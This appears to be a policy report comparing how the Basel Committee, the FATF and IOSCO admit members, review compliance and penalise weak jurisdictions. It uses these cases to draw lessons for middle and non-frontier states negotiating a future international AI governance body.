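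Lall's study also concerns banks, so it cannot show how much Korea or Indonesia gained by joining. Formally, the new members were early for Basel III, since all had been invited by June 2009 and the first proposals came out that December. But they lacked the friendships and staff exchanges through which, in Lall's account, the big banks heard of plans before anyone else.

The advantage of going first can also wear off. In December 2017 the committee agreed on an "output floor", which stops a bank's own models from cutting its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Walter notes that the broader move away from internal models has helped countries with less sophisticated financial systems. The critics of 2001 and 2002 got part of what they wanted about fifteen years later. The financial crisis, which had discredited the models, probably did more to cause this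 than the newcomers did.

### Requests that changed the text, and some that did not

Australia's request is the clearest evidence. Basel III requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets, mainly cash, central bank deposits and government bonds, to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Australia's governments had issued so few bonds that the country's banks would have had to buy most of them to meet the rule. The December 2009 draft had a narrow list of eligible assets.

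The December 2010 text added alternatives for countries with too few such assets. One let a bank pay its central bank for a committed line of credit and count that line towards the requirement. The Reserve Bank of Australia announced such a facility the same month. Banks used it from 2015, at an initial fee of 0.15% a year. Growth in government debt later allowed the authorities to phase it out by the end of 2022. South Africa, which also joined in 2009, set up a similar facility.

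Australia's request probably caused the change, because few other countries shared its problem and the wording appeared within a year and closely fitted that problem. The committee drafts in private, however, so this is an inference. It also helped that the larger members had little to lose from the exception, since the rule for their own banks stayed the same.

The issue of trade finance involved more countries. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the goods have shipped, and banks seldom lose money on these promises. Basel III introduced a leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total exposures relative to its capital, regardless of risk. The 2010 text counted every letter of credit at full value, and emerging economies worried that trade credit would become scarcer and more expensive. At the November 2010 summit in Seoul, held under Korea's presidency, G20 leaders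 asked for an evaluation of how regulation affected trade finance.

The committee relaxed some of its other capital rules for letters of credit in October 2011. In January 2014 it cut the share of a short-term trade letter of credit that counts towards the leverage ratio from 100% to 20%. At the minimum ratio of 3%, a bank now needs $6,000 of capital for a $1 million letter instead of $30,000. The emerging countries did not achieve this alone. Walter points out that major development banks and European members of the committee had raised the same concern, and he treats the case as an example of a successful alliance.

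Newer members have also helped to block proposals. After the crisis, the committee considered requiring banks to hold capital against bonds issued by their own government in its own currency, which most countries exempt. Several advanced and emerging members objected. In December 2017 the committee acknowledged that it had not reached consensus, so each country may keep the exemption. Blocking a proposal is fairly easy in a body that works by consensus, and Canada and others did the same at the G20 in 2010 to stop a common levy on banks.

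India's experience was worse. Its officials argued that the higher capital ratios would slow growth in emerging economies, where companies rely on banks for most of their credit, but the committee kept a single set of ratios. India's central bank then set its own requirements slightly above the Basel minimum, which suggests that the disagreement over growth and safety was partly within India. Indian officials also complained, with little result, about the effects abroad of requiring the largest global banks to hold extra debt to absorb losses. As late as 2019, officials from several emerging-economy members still wanted longer deadlines than the advanced economies had.

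In these cases, newer members did better when they asked for a narrow exception or resisted a change than when they tried to loosen the central rule. A middle power negotiating a standard on frontier models might do well to start with a clause that solves one of its own problems without changing the large states' rules. It would gain less than it might have hoped, but the clause would have a fair chance of surviving.

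### Influence, or something else

Walter asks why emerging countries that complain loudly about the International Monetary Fund have stayed fairly content in Basel. He read official documents and spoke off the record with current and former senior officials from advanced and emerging G20 countries, including in Beijing and Jakarta in 2019. His study covers the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial standard-setters.

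He found that most newcomers had limited influence. Duvvuri Subbarao, who governed India's central bank from 2008 to 2013, wrote that advanced economies would settle a deal before the meeting and present it for approval, so that emerging markets had "a vote but not a voice". A later deputy governor, N. S. Vishwanathan, thought this was slowly changing. Chinese officials had grown more confident that they could shape results, and other participants agreed that China's influence was rising. Regulators in one emerging country said they lacked the detailed data on individual banks needed to participate fully in some technical working groups.

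Walter replies that many members accept limited influence because the seat brings other benefits. He gives the most weight to learning. Indonesian officials said that discussing clearing houses for derivatives, well before their own market needed them, helped them anticipate future developments. A 2014 review by the Financial Stability Board also helped Indonesia move bank supervision from its central bank to a new agency. Members also learn about one another's weaknesses, which matters to a country that suffered from an American crisis it did not cause.

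Status matters less in Walter's account, though some officials found that colleagues from advanced economies now treated them as the people to call about their region. Members also value discretion in how they apply the rules. The phrase "national discretion" appears 22 times in the Basel III text of December 2017. The committee has also never defined the "internationally active banks" for which it writes the rules, so the United States can apply them to a handful of its largest banks while the EU applies them to nearly all of its own. This discretion makes membership less burdensome, but it cannot be the reason to join because, as Walter acknowledges, countries outside the committee have it too.

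The case for learning is persuasive, with some reservations. Most of the officials who described the benefits attend the meetings themselves, so they have reason to think the trips worthwhile. That no member has left is weak evidence of contentment, because a country that left would still face the rules. Walter also classes Korea as an advanced economy based on its income, so his findings about emerging members do not directly describe Korea, the most important case for comparison with today's middle powers.

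New members learn from the experienced regulators of advanced economies, so each additional inexperienced member makes the club less useful to those already inside. When Walter asked officials from the newer members whether to invite their neighbours, they usually preferred to keep the existing membership and have regional groups consult everyone else, though some supported a proposal for rotating seats. Rotation would help the countries that the present arrangement disadvantages; *Six Recommendations for Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets* (Rojas-Suarez and Beck, 2019) points out that the committee designed Basel III mainly around the stability of advanced economies. A state left out of a new AI body should not assume that the middle powers inside will argue for its admission.

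Learning from a seat might be worth more to non-frontier states in AI than it was in banking, because they have no frontier developer at home to inspect. A seat that gave regular access to test results and incident reports could be valuable even to a state that never changed the wording of the rules.

### Rules on paper

A government can adopt a standard without making its banks meet it. Walter, in an earlier book on East Asia, called this "mock compliance". Suppose a bank has 1,000 of risk-weighted loans and 90 of capital, a ratio of 9%. Borrowers then default on 40 of the loans. If the supervisor makes the bank record the loss, its capital falls to 50 and its ratio to about 5%, well below the 8% minimum. If the supervisor lets the bank delay recording the loss, the published ratio stays at 9%, and the bank is short of capital even though the regulation is exactly as the committee wrote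 it.

*Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey 2006) distinguishes "cosmetic" compliance from compliance that serves the Basel accord's purpose. It follows Japan, Korea and Taiwan from 1988 to 2003. All three complied formally for most of the period, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. Compliance was highly comprehensive only in Taiwan in the early 1990s and in Korea in the late 1990s and early 2000s, after Korea's financial crisis.

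Chey finds that market pressure and fear of foreign regulators helped to secure formal compliance but could not secure actual compliance. That required domestic enforcement, which depended on whether the authorities could cope with banks that did not meet the requirements, who would bear the cost, and how independent the regulator was.

A seat on the committee was neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to apply the rules seriously. Korea began to comply in earnest about a decade before it was invited to join, while Japan's membership from the beginning did not ensure serious compliance. A count of countries with AI safety laws could likewise overstate how seriously those laws are applied, because it would include a government that requires developers to publish safety tests but accepts whatever they publish.

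The committee addresses uneven application of its standards through a form of peer review, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme. A team mostly from other members' authorities compares a country's regulations with the Basel text and grades them from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2025 the committee rated Britain "largely compliant", one notch below the top, on two standards, for stable funding and large exposures, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Reviews of how members have applied the final Basel III capital rules have begun.

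The reviews change regulations. Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that the reviews identified 98 flaws in national rules and that authorities had dealt with most of them. Turkey amended several regulations before the cut-off date for its 2016 assessment, and South Africa's central bank called the review team's input a key driver of its improvements. Smaller members can also publicize good grades. Indonesia's regulator boasted in 2016 that its capital rules had earned the same grade as those of the United States and a higher one than the EU's.

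But the review mainly compares a member's written rules with the Basel standards. It is more likely to catch a missing provision than to catch a supervisor who lets banks hide bad loans, the problem Chey found in Japan. A good grade can also go out of date. India was rated compliant in 2015, but by 2019 it had fallen somewhat behind its G20 peers on the newer standards. A member with a poor grade faces little penalty beyond embarrassment.

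### Basel III at the end of 2026

The committee agreed the last major part of Basel III in December 2017, and members were supposed to have it in force by January 2023. The Basel Committee found that, at the end of September 2025, the revised rules on credit risk, operational risk and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions, and the revised rules on market risk, which cover banks' trading, were in effect in nearly 40%. Only about a third of members had everything in place, according to Risk.net's *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, and neither Turkey nor India had any of the revised rules fully in effect. In March 2026 the governors and heads of supervision said about 75% of jurisdictions had applied the outstanding standards or soon would, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation*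 (2026).

The United States is the most important member that has not yet adopted the final Basel III rules. Its three federal banking agencies proposed rules in July 2023, but banks fiercely opposed them. On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a new package, which Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes as a second full attempt. The package formally rescinds the 2023 proposal (Holland & Knight, 2026). It would replace two parallel capital calculations with one for the largest banks, broadly those with at least $700 billion in assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). It gives banks no deadline, according to Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026).

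On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on final rules before the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Even if it does, the United States will have taken nine years to write into its regulations a standard that its officials helped negotiate. An international text on AI could take even longer to adopt, because it would have no federal licensing authority behind it.

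The American delay has slowed countries that were ready to move. Most of the framework is already in effect in the EU, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, but the European Commission has twice postponed the market risk rules so that European banks would not face them before American ones. In January 2025 Britain put off its start date by a year, to January 2027, to wait for clarity about American plans. Canada had most of the final rules in force by 2023, but in February 2025 its regulator suspended further increases in the output floor until it could see what other jurisdictions would do.

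## Answering rules enforced by blacklist: the Financial Action Task Force

The Basel Committee can do little more than embarrass a member that applies its rules badly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has a harsher method. Three times a year, it names the countries whose controls on money laundering and terrorist financing it considers weak. Most of the countries it names were not among the members that agreed the standards.

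### How sixteen members came to set rules for 200 jurisdictions

The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 to deal with the profits of the drug trade. The founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. In 1990 they issued forty Recommendations, including making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check their customers' identities. Until the late 1990s they applied these mainly to themselves.

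Criminals could avoid the rules by moving money through a country that had none, so the members needed other countries to adopt them. They encouraged those countries to form regional bodies, most of which date from 1997 to 2004, according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task Force*, a review by the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4. A country that joins one commits to follow the FATF standards and be inspected. From 2000 the FATF also blacklisted countries that it considered uncooperative. After the attacks of September 2001 it added terrorist financing to its mandate, which made it politically harder for countries to refuse.

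The network includes more than 200 jurisdictions, but only 38 are full members, alongside the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The 38 include Russia, whose membership the others suspended in February 2023.

Full membership grew slowly. Twelve members joined by 1992, most of them European but including Hong Kong, Singapore and Turkey. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico followed in 2000, Russia and South Africa in 2003, China in 2007, Korea in 2009 and India in 2010. Only Malaysia, Israel, Saudi Arabia and, in 2023, Indonesia have joined since.

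A candidate must first be "strategically important", which U4 explains as having a large population, a large economy or a developed banking sector. It must also be active in its regional body, and a minister must commit the government in writing to the Recommendations. The country then attends as an observer while a team of foreign experts assesses its laws and how well they work. The members decide by consensus whether the result is good enough.

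Korea helped found the Asia/Pacific regional body in 1997, created a financial intelligence unit in 2001 and became an FATF observer in 2006. Inspectors visited in late 2008, FATF members adopted the inspectors' report in June 2009, and Korea joined that October. It had received its seat on the Basel Committee seven months earlier without an examination. The FATF did not require full compliance, since India joined in 2010 with gaps in its laws and a plan to close them.

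The Basel Committee invited Indonesia to join in 2009 because it belonged to the G20, but the FATF did not admit it until fourteen years later, after every other G20 country. The FATF rewards preparation more than Basel did. However, a small country such as Namibia would probably not qualify as strategically important even if it met every Recommendation.

Korea has used its FATF seat well. It held the presidency in 2015–16, six years after joining, and hosts the organisation's training institute in Busan.

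### From an inspection to a bank's decision

The FATF calls its peer reviews mutual evaluations. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a process that takes more than a year. At least six months before experts visit the country, FATF staff agree a timetable with its government, which must then supply laws, statistics and other evidence. About five experts, usually officials from other countries, visit for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks then pass before the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, discusses their report. During that time the government can dispute the draft grades.

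The experts grade a country on each of the forty Recommendations, mainly on whether the necessary law or institution exists. They also grade it on each of eleven "immediate outcomes", on whether the system works. In the round of evaluations that ended in 2024, a country risked listing if, for example, it had poor grades on twenty Recommendations or on three of six core ones, or the lowest grade on six of the eleven outcomes. These thresholds appear in *The Future of FATF Recommendation 8* (van Broekhoven, Goswami and colleagues, 2023), a study by an organisation that campaigns on how the rules affect charities. A country at risk normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it.

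A country that promises to fix its problems goes on the "grey list" and works through an agreed plan. Countries with serious failings go on the "black list", and most of those listed have done little to correct them. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 grey-listed jurisdictions in June, from Kuwait and Monaco to Haiti and South Sudan. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports in *International cooperation* (2026) that in October the members removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, leaving 18, and warned Vietnam about its slow progress. The black list consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

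The FATF asks governments to make their banks end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks. Banks use these relationships to make cross-border payments for one another. The FATF asks for much less against grey-listed countries. According to FIN-FSA, members should take the findings into account, but the FATF does not require extra checks and discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

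Many banks react to a grey-listing anyway. Their compliance software assigns each country a risk rating, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that banks often update these ratings only when the FATF publishes its list. Payments then face more checks, and a bank may close a correspondent account because the checks cost more than the account earns. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must by law make extra checks for those countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* finds that 88% of the countries on the FATF's lists are also on the EU's.

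After the FATF grey-listed Vanuatu, Australian and American banks closed accounts there. U4 reports that Vanuatu's parliament quickly changed the law and the country left the FATF list, but it remained on the EU's list.

### What a listing costs

Researchers disagree about how much money a grey-listed country loses. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki used monthly records from 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. After a listing, the number of payments into a country fell by 7–10%, while the number going out did not change consistently. They measured the number of payments rather than their value, and found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

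Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated a much larger loss, with capital inflows falling by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $1.9 billion in a quarter. They studied quarterly capital flows in 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and used machine learning to choose which other influences, such as growth and interest rates, to control for. But domestic investors also moved money abroad a few quarters before the announcement, so some of the damage may come from the weaknesses that led to the listing or from news of a bad evaluation.

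Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate these effects in a sample of 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325–650 million for the same country. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published a listing, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts. Their figures exclude money that moved to transfer companies or cryptocurrencies, so the country's total loss may be smaller.

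Other evidence suggests that a listing may have no general effect. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that being listed cut cross-border bank lending to a country by about 15%, but missing data had left only ten listed countries in her main sample. Later researchers repeated the analysis with 47 listed countries and 88 that the FATF had never listed, and the estimated fall shrank to 2–3%, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also found no systematic fall in portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Their explanation was that banks learn little from a country's place on one list, because they consult dozens of lists and buy detailed information on individual clients.

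Most of this evidence fits a moderate fall in inflows, mainly in emerging economies open to foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold's figure is probably too high. The comparison around the publication date is the best evidence that the list itself does some harm, because a country's underlying problems are unlikely to worsen suddenly that week. The effect is still small enough for other studies to miss.

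Reforming before a listing may bring benefits. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) studied the effect of being evaluated, whether or not a listing followed. The FATF fixes the order of evaluations years in advance, so the study could compare countries under review with others whose turn had not come. Over four years, trade with other countries fell by 3.7% but foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Authorities detected 31% more money laundering cases, though the study found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud.

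Governments act on the threat of blacklisting even though economists have not settled how large it is, but some comply only on paper. U4 cites a report by the UN's adviser on Africa, which found that some governments had rushed through laws under pressure and then lacked the money, skills or political will to apply them. Chey found the same gap between formal and actual compliance with banking rules in Japan.

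The threat of listing also falls unevenly. The FATF listed 65 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2020. None was in the G7, and only Argentina, Indonesia and Turkey were in the G20. Bias may not fully explain this pattern, because wealth and size are the main predictors of good grades in Fracassi and colleagues' study. FATF membership does not guarantee protection either, since the FATF grey-listed Turkey again in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

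### Consensus and the regional bodies

The plenary adopts standards by consensus, so each member can in effect veto a new one. A member under evaluation cannot use this power to protect its own grades. Although members are formally equal, some have more influence than others, and van Broekhoven and colleagues call it a public secret that the US Treasury's delegation has the most.

Countries that are not FATF members work through nine regional bodies, which are associate members. Three cover parts of Africa, and the others cover Asia and the Pacific, Eurasia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and North Africa, and European countries outside the FATF. The regional bodies evaluate their own members, attend FATF plenaries, join working groups and see the documents, but they cannot block a decision.

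The FATF's principles state that it depends on input from its regional bodies as much as on input from its own members. U4 found little public information on whether this happens in practice. It cites a 2022 study by Moraes, which concluded that the regional bodies spend most of their effort on monitoring compliance and much less on shaping the standards. It also cites a UN panel's proposal to group non-members into constituencies, each with a formal voice in the plenary. Opponents say this would weaken the standards.

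The FATF describes the network as an "inclusive framework", but its account of a June 2025 meeting with the regional chairs gives Moraes some support. The chairs reported on how they were carrying out the network's priorities and preparing their members for evaluations, and the account includes no request from them to change a standard. A year later the FATF (2026) launched a Global Strategy Group in which the chairs advise the FATF's president. This gives them a regular chance to raise problems early, but the group is only consultative.

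Regional bodies can set an agenda within their own region. In 2013–14 Namibia's representative raised the problem of wildlife crime in the regional body for eastern and southern Africa, which then began studying how poachers launder their profits. The FATF published its own report on the subject in 2020, after China made it a priority of its presidency. The African work may have helped, but the subject reached the top of the FATF's agenda when a powerful member chose it.

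Since October 2024 the FATF has also invited a few non-members to speak for themselves. Under its Guest Initiative, a country attends plenaries and working groups for a year, with its own seat and flag. The Cayman Islands and Senegal came first, followed by Kenya. The FATF then invited Jamaica and Nigeria for the three plenaries from October 2025 to June 2026. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand took their places in October 2026 (O'Donoghue, 2026, *FATF adds Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to its ‘Guest Initiative’*).

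Guests attend only the open sessions and have no veto. Kenya was on the grey list when it became a guest in February 2025 and was still on it in June 2026. A guest's one-year term is also short compared with the time it takes to revise a Recommendation. The main benefit is probably that a guest can learn of a proposal before the public consultation, and Lall's study of Basel suggests that comments still matter at that stage. The FATF's announcements do not credit any guest with changing a standard.

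### Changes won from outside

Outsiders had an early success against the FATF's first blacklist. In June 2000 the FATF named fifteen "non-cooperative countries and territories", including Israel, Russia, the Philippines and the Bahamas. It added eight more in 2001, among them Indonesia and Nigeria. FATF members wrote the criteria and reviewed only non-members. Small states objected to this as unfair, as they did to the OECD's campaign against tax havens in the same years.

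The objection had the most effect at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The FATF wanted both institutions to include money laundering in their regular assessments of countries. Unlike the FATF, both had boards that represented developing countries. Directors argued that a blacklist of selected countries did not belong with assessments that were voluntary and treated all members alike. In 2002 the boards agreed to a trial, on the condition that the FATF start no new round of blacklisting during it.

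The FATF never added another country under that procedure, and it removed the last one, Myanmar, in October 2006. In 2004, a single method for assessing both members and non-members came into use. The victory was incomplete. The G20 called for action against uncooperative countries in 2009, and the FATF began publishing lists again in 2010, now based mainly on evaluations that its own members also undergo. Countries on the first list could still become members later. Russia joined the FATF in 2003, within a year of leaving the list, and Israel and Indonesia joined much later.

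Charities changed Recommendation 8 from outside the FATF. The FATF wrote it in haste after September 2001 and described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Governments with strict controls on charities got better grades, so Egypt and Tunisia, under authoritarian rule, scored above Norway. A coalition of non-profits formed in 2013 and argued that the standard gave governments an excuse to suppress their critics. It also warned that this threatened the FATF's reputation, and that warning may have been more effective.

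At a meeting in Busan in June 2016, during Korea's presidency, the members removed the phrase and told governments to concentrate on the charities actually at risk. There is no sign that Korea drove the change. Further changes in 2023 required measures to be "focused, proportionate and risk-based" and made clear that countries should not impose banks' reporting duties on charities. Van Broekhoven and colleagues credit the coalition's lobbying. Their organisation has a stake in that account, but the new wording closely follows what the coalition had asked for. By then many countries had written the old approach into law, and Van Broekhoven and colleagues report that the restrictions largely remained.

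Developing countries and aid organisations had a different complaint, that heavy checks shut poor people out of banking. Someone without an identity document or a formal job may be unable to open an account, and will then use cash, which the authorities cannot trace. In February 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 1, which covers matching checks to risk. Measures must now be "proportionate" to the risk, and governments must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Mexico held the presidency at the time and had made financial inclusion a key objective. In June 2026 the FATF also gave observer status to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies. The FATF had partly acknowledged the complaint about exclusion in guidance in 2008, but it changed the main text only when a member with similar problems held the presidency.

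It is harder to say who secured the recent change to the listing criteria. More than a third of the world's least developed countries have been on the grey list, according to IFC Review's *A united front*. African institutions had long complained that the process took too little account of countries with few trained staff. Under the new rules (FATF, 2024), a country with poor grades is a priority for review if it is an FATF member, is a high-income country with more than two banks, or has a financial sector worth over $10 billion. The FATF will leave out the least developed countries unless it finds a significant risk, and may give those it does review two years to improve instead of one.

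The FATF expects this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. None of the four countries it added in 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Iraq) is a least developed country. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were still on the list in October because of earlier reviews. The announcement does not say who asked for the change. The members also had their own reason for it, since small, poor countries took up time the members wanted to spend on larger financial centres.

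The FATF can also adopt a rule that began in a wider body. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. The United States and Ireland, then an elected member of the Council, drafted the resolution. The FATF wrote that exemption into Recommendation 6 in June 2026. Ireland is also a member of the FATF, but the Council resolution gave it a text that other FATF members could hardly refuse, and it had the United States as a partner from the start.

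### Certifying countries for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues set out an AI version of this system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), with the FATF as one of their models. A new international organisation would certify jurisdictions whose rules and enforcement met a minimum standard, and each government would supervise its own developers. Participating states would ban imports of products with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction anywhere in their supply chain, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.

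This design avoids some difficulties of inspecting companies directly. Foreign assessors would not need to see a developer's trade secrets, and they could begin with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a regulator can demand safety tests or stop a release. The FATF began with similar questions about the law and did not grade results until 2013. An AI body would have to grade results sooner, because a law that requires tests is of little use if nobody can tell whether the tests are good.

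An AI blacklist would also need companies to have a reason to react to it. Banks take FATF lists seriously because their supervisors can fine them for handling dirty money. Most companies that buy AI services have no supervisor who asks where the model came from. Import bans would give them a reason to react, but only in countries willing to enforce the bans.

The United States is the greatest difficulty. It would fail a standard that required governments to have the power to stop a release, because its federal government has disclaimed mandatory licensing. The other participants would then have to ban American AI products, which most could not realistically do. They would more likely write a weaker standard that the United States already met. The FATF's founders had an easier task, since their first Recommendations drew heavily on the national laws of countries such as the United States.

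Non-frontier states would therefore be most exposed to the penalties. A country that hosts large data centres but has few regulators could lose its supply of American chips. The import ban could also hurt countries that pass certification. If the United States remained uncertified, a Kenyan company that built its service on an American model could lose its European customers, whatever Kenya's own rules were.

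Governments in this position would do best to negotiate protections before the organisation exists. The FATF took 24 years after its first blacklist to exempt most of the least developed countries, and it still has no formal procedure for appealing against a plenary decision. Countries without an AI industry could ask at the start for a similar exemption and for the right to appeal to someone other than the members who made the decision. Appeals should be heard before a listing is published, because the FATF's record suggests that removal from a list does not bring back all the lost business.

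## Earning entry by meeting a shared test: IOSCO

The FATF evaluates countries that apply its standards, whether or not their governments want it to. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, instead introduced a voluntary test for its members in 2002. Regulators that passed could ask one another for evidence in fraud and insider trading cases. IOSCO waited eleven years before penalising members that had not passed.

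### From the Technical Committee to the Board

Until 2009 Mexico was the only developing country on the Technical Committee, the small group that started most of IOSCO's important work. Griffith-Jones's membership list for July 2009 shows two seats for Canada, held by the regulators of Ontario and Quebec.

On 19 February 2009, three months after G20 leaders called for wider membership, the committee invited Brazil, China and India to join, according to IOSCO's *Quarterly Update Spring 2009* (2009). Langton (2009) reported in *IOSCO adds major emerging markets to prominent committee* that it chose them for their capital markets and the development of their regulatory systems.

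In May 2012 IOSCO replaced the Technical Committee and two other bodies with a single Board. According to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2012*, every former member of the Technical Committee got one of the 32 seats, and the rest went to representatives of four regions and to the chair and vice-chair of the Emerging Markets Committee. Keeping every old member probably made the reform easier to agree on but limited how much power it shifted. The Board had grown to 35 regulators by late 2025.

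IOSCO also merged the separate policy groups that the Technical and Emerging Markets Committees had run, a less visible change that may have mattered more. Regulators from less developed markets could now work on a text from the start, when it is easiest to change, as Lall found at Basel.

### What the 2002 memorandum tests

Suppose someone in one country learns of a takeover in advance and buys shares through a bank account in another. The regulator investigating the trade needs to know who owns the account, but a secrecy law may stop its foreign counterpart from sharing the owner's name. Regulators used to handle such cases through bilateral agreements. Eight regulators would need 28 agreements to cover every pair, and 130 regulators would need 8,385.

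After the attacks of September 2001, IOSCO began work on a single agreement for all its members, the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, which they endorsed in May 2002. Regulators that sign it commit to obtaining evidence for one another and keeping it confidential. The agreement is not legally binding and does not override national law, so IOSCO checks an applicant's national law before letting the regulator sign.

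Under the procedure in IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions*, a regulator answers nine questions and attaches the laws behind each answer. It must show, for example, that it can get the bank and brokerage records needed to reconstruct a trade, identify the person behind a company that traded, and send its findings abroad. It must also explain any secrecy law that might interfere.

One of seven verification teams then examines the answers. Each team consists of enforcement specialists from other members and must include regulators from both developed and emerging markets. The team questions the applicant, often over several months, and shows it a draft report. A Screening Group, made up of regulators that have already signed, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. If the group intends to recommend against the applicant, it must hear the applicant first.

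The chairs of the Board, the emerging markets committee and the group that monitors the memorandum decide on applications. An applicant that disagrees can ask the Board to review the decision.

A regulator that passes goes on a public list, Appendix A, and can start making requests. One that fails can go on Appendix B if it commits to seeking the powers it lacks. It gets no rights under the memorandum, but it learns which provision of its law is the obstacle and can take that finding to its parliament.

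IOSCO mainly checks legal powers, so a regulator could pass and then answer requests slowly or badly. The three chairs can remove a signatory that stops cooperating, though IOSCO did not introduce a handbook with time limits for handling such cases until October 2024. Still, regulators exchanged information under the memorandum 6,359 times in 2024, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2024*, up from 56 times in 2003, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 Years of Facilitating Cross Border Enforcement Cooperation*.

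### Pressure on those left out

| Date | Full signatories | IOSCO's policy |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | Members may apply |
| March 2009 | 52 | Since 2005, new members must apply |
| 2010 | 67 | All members to sign by January 2013 |
| September 2013 | 97 | Public list of non-signatories; penalties agreed |
| 2014 | 103 | Penalties extended to more committees |
| 2022 | 129 | Full membership requires signature |
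| End of 2024 | 130 | Unchanged |

IOSCO (2013) phased in the penalties over a year. From September 2013, a regulator that had not signed could not put forward candidates for leadership posts. In March 2014, IOSCO would ask non-signatories already in such posts to step down. Non-signatories would lose their places on policy committees that June and their votes that September. IOSCO also offered them technical help and political support in getting their laws changed.

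Some members added their own pressure. India accepted certain foreign investors only from countries that had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral agreement with India's regulator, according to Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation*. Global Custodian reported that Hong Kong's regulator expected foreign companies seeking a listing to come from places that cooperated with it. These rules gave foreign companies and investors a reason to want their own regulators to sign.

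Several countries changed their laws to qualify. Korea and Uruguay, previously on Appendix B, became full signatories in 2010 after amending their laws, according to A-Team Insight. Andorra, long known for bank secrecy, passed a new law on its financial regulator in May 2013 and signed that September. Peru is on Appendix B in an old list published by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, but by 2022 it had signed the stricter version of the memorandum.

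In 2006, Switzerland loosened its limits on giving foreign regulators information about bank clients, and in 2010 it became a full signatory. Until then, it had sat on the Technical Committee without passing the test that IOSCO was urging everyone else to pass.

It is hard to tell how much the penalties achieved. Fifteen regulators signed between March 2009 and 2010, before IOSCO had threatened penalties, and only six signed in the year after it adopted them. The members that had not yet signed by then probably had the laws that were hardest to change, so the slowdown does not show that the penalties failed. Indonesia was among those that signed in 2014, as the penalties were taking effect.

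### The stricter version

IOSCO's members adopted an enhanced memorandum in 2016 and opened it to applications the next year. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* lists the extra powers a regulator needs. It must be able to obtain auditors' working papers and make a witness attend an interview, although the witness need not answer. It must either freeze assets for a foreign regulator or help that regulator find a legal way to do so. It must also be able to get internet and telephone records showing who contacted whom, without the content.

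A regulator that cannot get the internet and telephone records can sign at a lower tier. There is no waiting list like the one in Appendix B, and regulators that don't sign face no penalty.

Take-up of the enhanced memorandum has been slow. In May 2025 Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 earlier signatories, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025). It had therefore gained 30 signatories in eight years, while the original gained 52 in less than seven. The lack of penalties may be part of the reason, but the original had none in those years either, apart from the rule for new members. The new powers are also harder to get through a parliament because they apply to telephone records and private property.

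### Who gained influence

There are two competing theories of who shapes financial rules. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that regulators in the dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, act first and others adjust. Whether others copy them depends on whether they would benefit, and the centre applies pressure when their refusal harms it. A country that earns money from bank secrecy gains little by giving it up, so it will tend to hold out until the centre pressures it.

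Bach and Newman (2007), in *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy*, argue that to influence international rules, a jurisdiction needs regulatory capacity as well as a large market. Regulatory capacity is the ability to write, monitor and enforce rules for that market, which takes expertise, clear lines of responsibility and the legal power to punish violations. They use this to explain why the EU's influence grew as it built up its regulators.

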